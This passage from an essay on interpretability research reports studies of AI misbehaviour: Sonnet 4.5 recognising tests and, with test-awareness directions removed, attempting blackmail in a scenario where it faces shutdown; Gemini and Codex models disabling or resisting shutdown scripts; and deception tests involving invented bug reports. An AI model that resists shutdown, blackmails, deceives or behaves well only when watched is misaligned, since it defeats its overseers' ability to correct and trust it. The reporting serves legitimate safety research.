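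The lens can also miss things. It works best for concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single token, and some of the word lists it produces make no sense. Many routine computations don't depend on the representations it finds, and the researchers warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not depend on them either, so an unremarkable list is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Models that recognise a test

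When Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. This gave Anthropic's researchers a practical reason to look for the model's unspoken thoughts. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted from the model's activations a direction representing awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%.

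They had found the direction by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better, although researchers had worked on autoencoders for years, partly to find cleaner directions for concepts like this one.

The workspace study later examined one such test. The model plays an office assistant who learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for about 30 words related to tests and fiction, then ran the scenario 180 times with and without the change.

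| Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail test | Unchanged | Without the test-related directions |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the situation was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

This shows that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour. It wasn't the only one, because the altered model usually still refused to blackmail anyone and gave ethical reasons.

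Developers want to use such a result to predict what the model would do if the situation were real, which is harder because the altered model is not the one people will use. The subtracted direction might also carry something besides awareness of a test, so subtracting it could itself cause the misbehaviour. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened with Sonnet 4.5, but says researchers should check for it. The team also reports that several steering directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to any blackmail, so a model's silence about being tested is not enough to show that an intervention has worked as intended.

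### Changing behaviour by training what a model would say

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say different things when asked to reflect should change its behavior even when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model partway through tasks, asked a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained it to answer in line with Anthropic's written principles. They didn't train it on how to continue the task.

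They then tested the model without interruptions. In one test, it had to report on work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. In the other, it played a professional with hidden instructions to deceive the user. A language model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

| Dishonesty score | Before training | After training | After training, with the new ethics-related directions removed |
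|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Following hidden instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared in the lens while the model was reading the test. Removing the directions for these words and related ones reversed nearly all of the improvement on the first test and some of it on the second. (On the second, the same removal also made the original model more dishonest, from 0.38 to 0.48.)

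I find this the most persuasive result in the study, because researchers used an account of the model's representations to predict the effect of a new kind of training. It also combines two of the positions, since knowledge of the representations suggested what to train and the training then made the change. However, the study compares the trained model with the model before training, so we can't tell whether developers could have done as well by training it directly on honest reports.

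### Sparse autoencoders and simpler tools

New methods need to be compared with simpler ones, and sparse autoencoders have often done badly in these comparisons. The DeepMind team, which worked on them for much of 2024, at first judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. It later concluded that it had learned little this way, because nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error meant for understanding the model.

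The team learned more from tasks with a clear right answer. It had expected a classifier that used a few readable features to work better than an ordinary probe on data unlike the training data, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. The team cites one exception, in which autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, but they did worse when the data were only in English.

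Because autoencoders don't need labels, they are still useful when researchers don't know what to look for. The DeepMind team credits them with finding, for example, that language models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing. Comparing autoencoders and probes only as classifiers therefore leaves out the autoencoders' main strength. But the comparison is evidence against the hope that a dictionary of features would be a better basis for every task.

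Questioning a model or changing its prompt takes even less work. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The model was solving a series of mathematics problems and had information that it would be shut down before the end. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied.

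The researchers explained the behaviour and predicted what would change it without examining any activations. Their explanation might not extend to other models. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

Experiences like these led the DeepMind team to replace complete reverse-engineering as its main goal with what it calls pragmatic interpretability. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presents the change as a way to connect research to concrete safety goals. Researchers start with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then choose a "proxy task", a related task on which they can measure progress with today's models. They try prompts, probes and steering first, and develop more complicated methods only if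 these fail.

The team gives two main reasons for the change. First, models now show behaviours, such as recognising evaluations, that make safety questions testable, whereas most methods for tracing mechanisms still struggle with long reasoning and tool use. Second, progress towards complete explanations has disappointed the team. Autoencoders still leave substantial errors, and when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate. The useful results so far have come from partial understanding. The team says that recovering whole algorithms should remain one approach among several, and that researchers who pursue it should demonstrate its value on tasks.

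In a reply to the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this way of choosing projects may discourage the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Rohin Shah, whom the team thanks for shaping its views, replied that most progress comes from smaller steps, and that such steps in safety research can also substantially reduce risk. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

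The workspace study partly supports both sides. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that Lindsey, who worked on the study, finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not for guiding the research. He and his colleagues set out to find representations that a model could report, then discovered that the model also reasons with them. Yet the discovery is convincing largely because they checked it on measurable tasks, as the pragmatists recommend.

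Judging methods only by today's tasks can also mislead. Few methods do better than reading a model's written reasoning when that reasoning is candid. But this would be much less useful with a model that concealed its reasons, which is one of the main cases where people would want to look inside. Barez and colleagues list this kind of gap, between a proxy task and what it stands for, among the field's open problems.

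### Predictions about untested behaviour

Detection and steering have mostly relied on representations, without an account of the steps in between. Changing the training or the prompt can also alter behaviour, sometimes more easily.

An algorithm should help most with prediction, but there is little evidence on this, and predicting the effect of changing a model is different from predicting what an unaltered model will do. The DeepMind team gives the example of a claim that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. If this is true, removing the direction should stop the model from refusing, and it does. This result confirms what the direction does, but we can't use it to predict which requests an unaltered model will refuse.

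People have had some success using each level of understanding to predict how unaltered models behave. Researchers used the training objective to find GPT-4's miscounting, and a recovered circuit to find a small sparse model's errors with brackets. Studying AlphaZero's representations helped grandmasters anticipate its moves.

We can't tell from these successes which level predicts best, because they involve different systems and tasks. In a fair test, four groups would forecast the same model's behaviour in the same untested situations. One group would receive the record of the model's training, another its representations and a third a recovered circuit, while the fourth could only question the model. Marks's experiment came closest to this design, but its teams had to find an objective rather than forecast behaviour, and some could find it by searching the dataset. For now, the circuit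 group could take part only if the test concerned a narrow behaviour.
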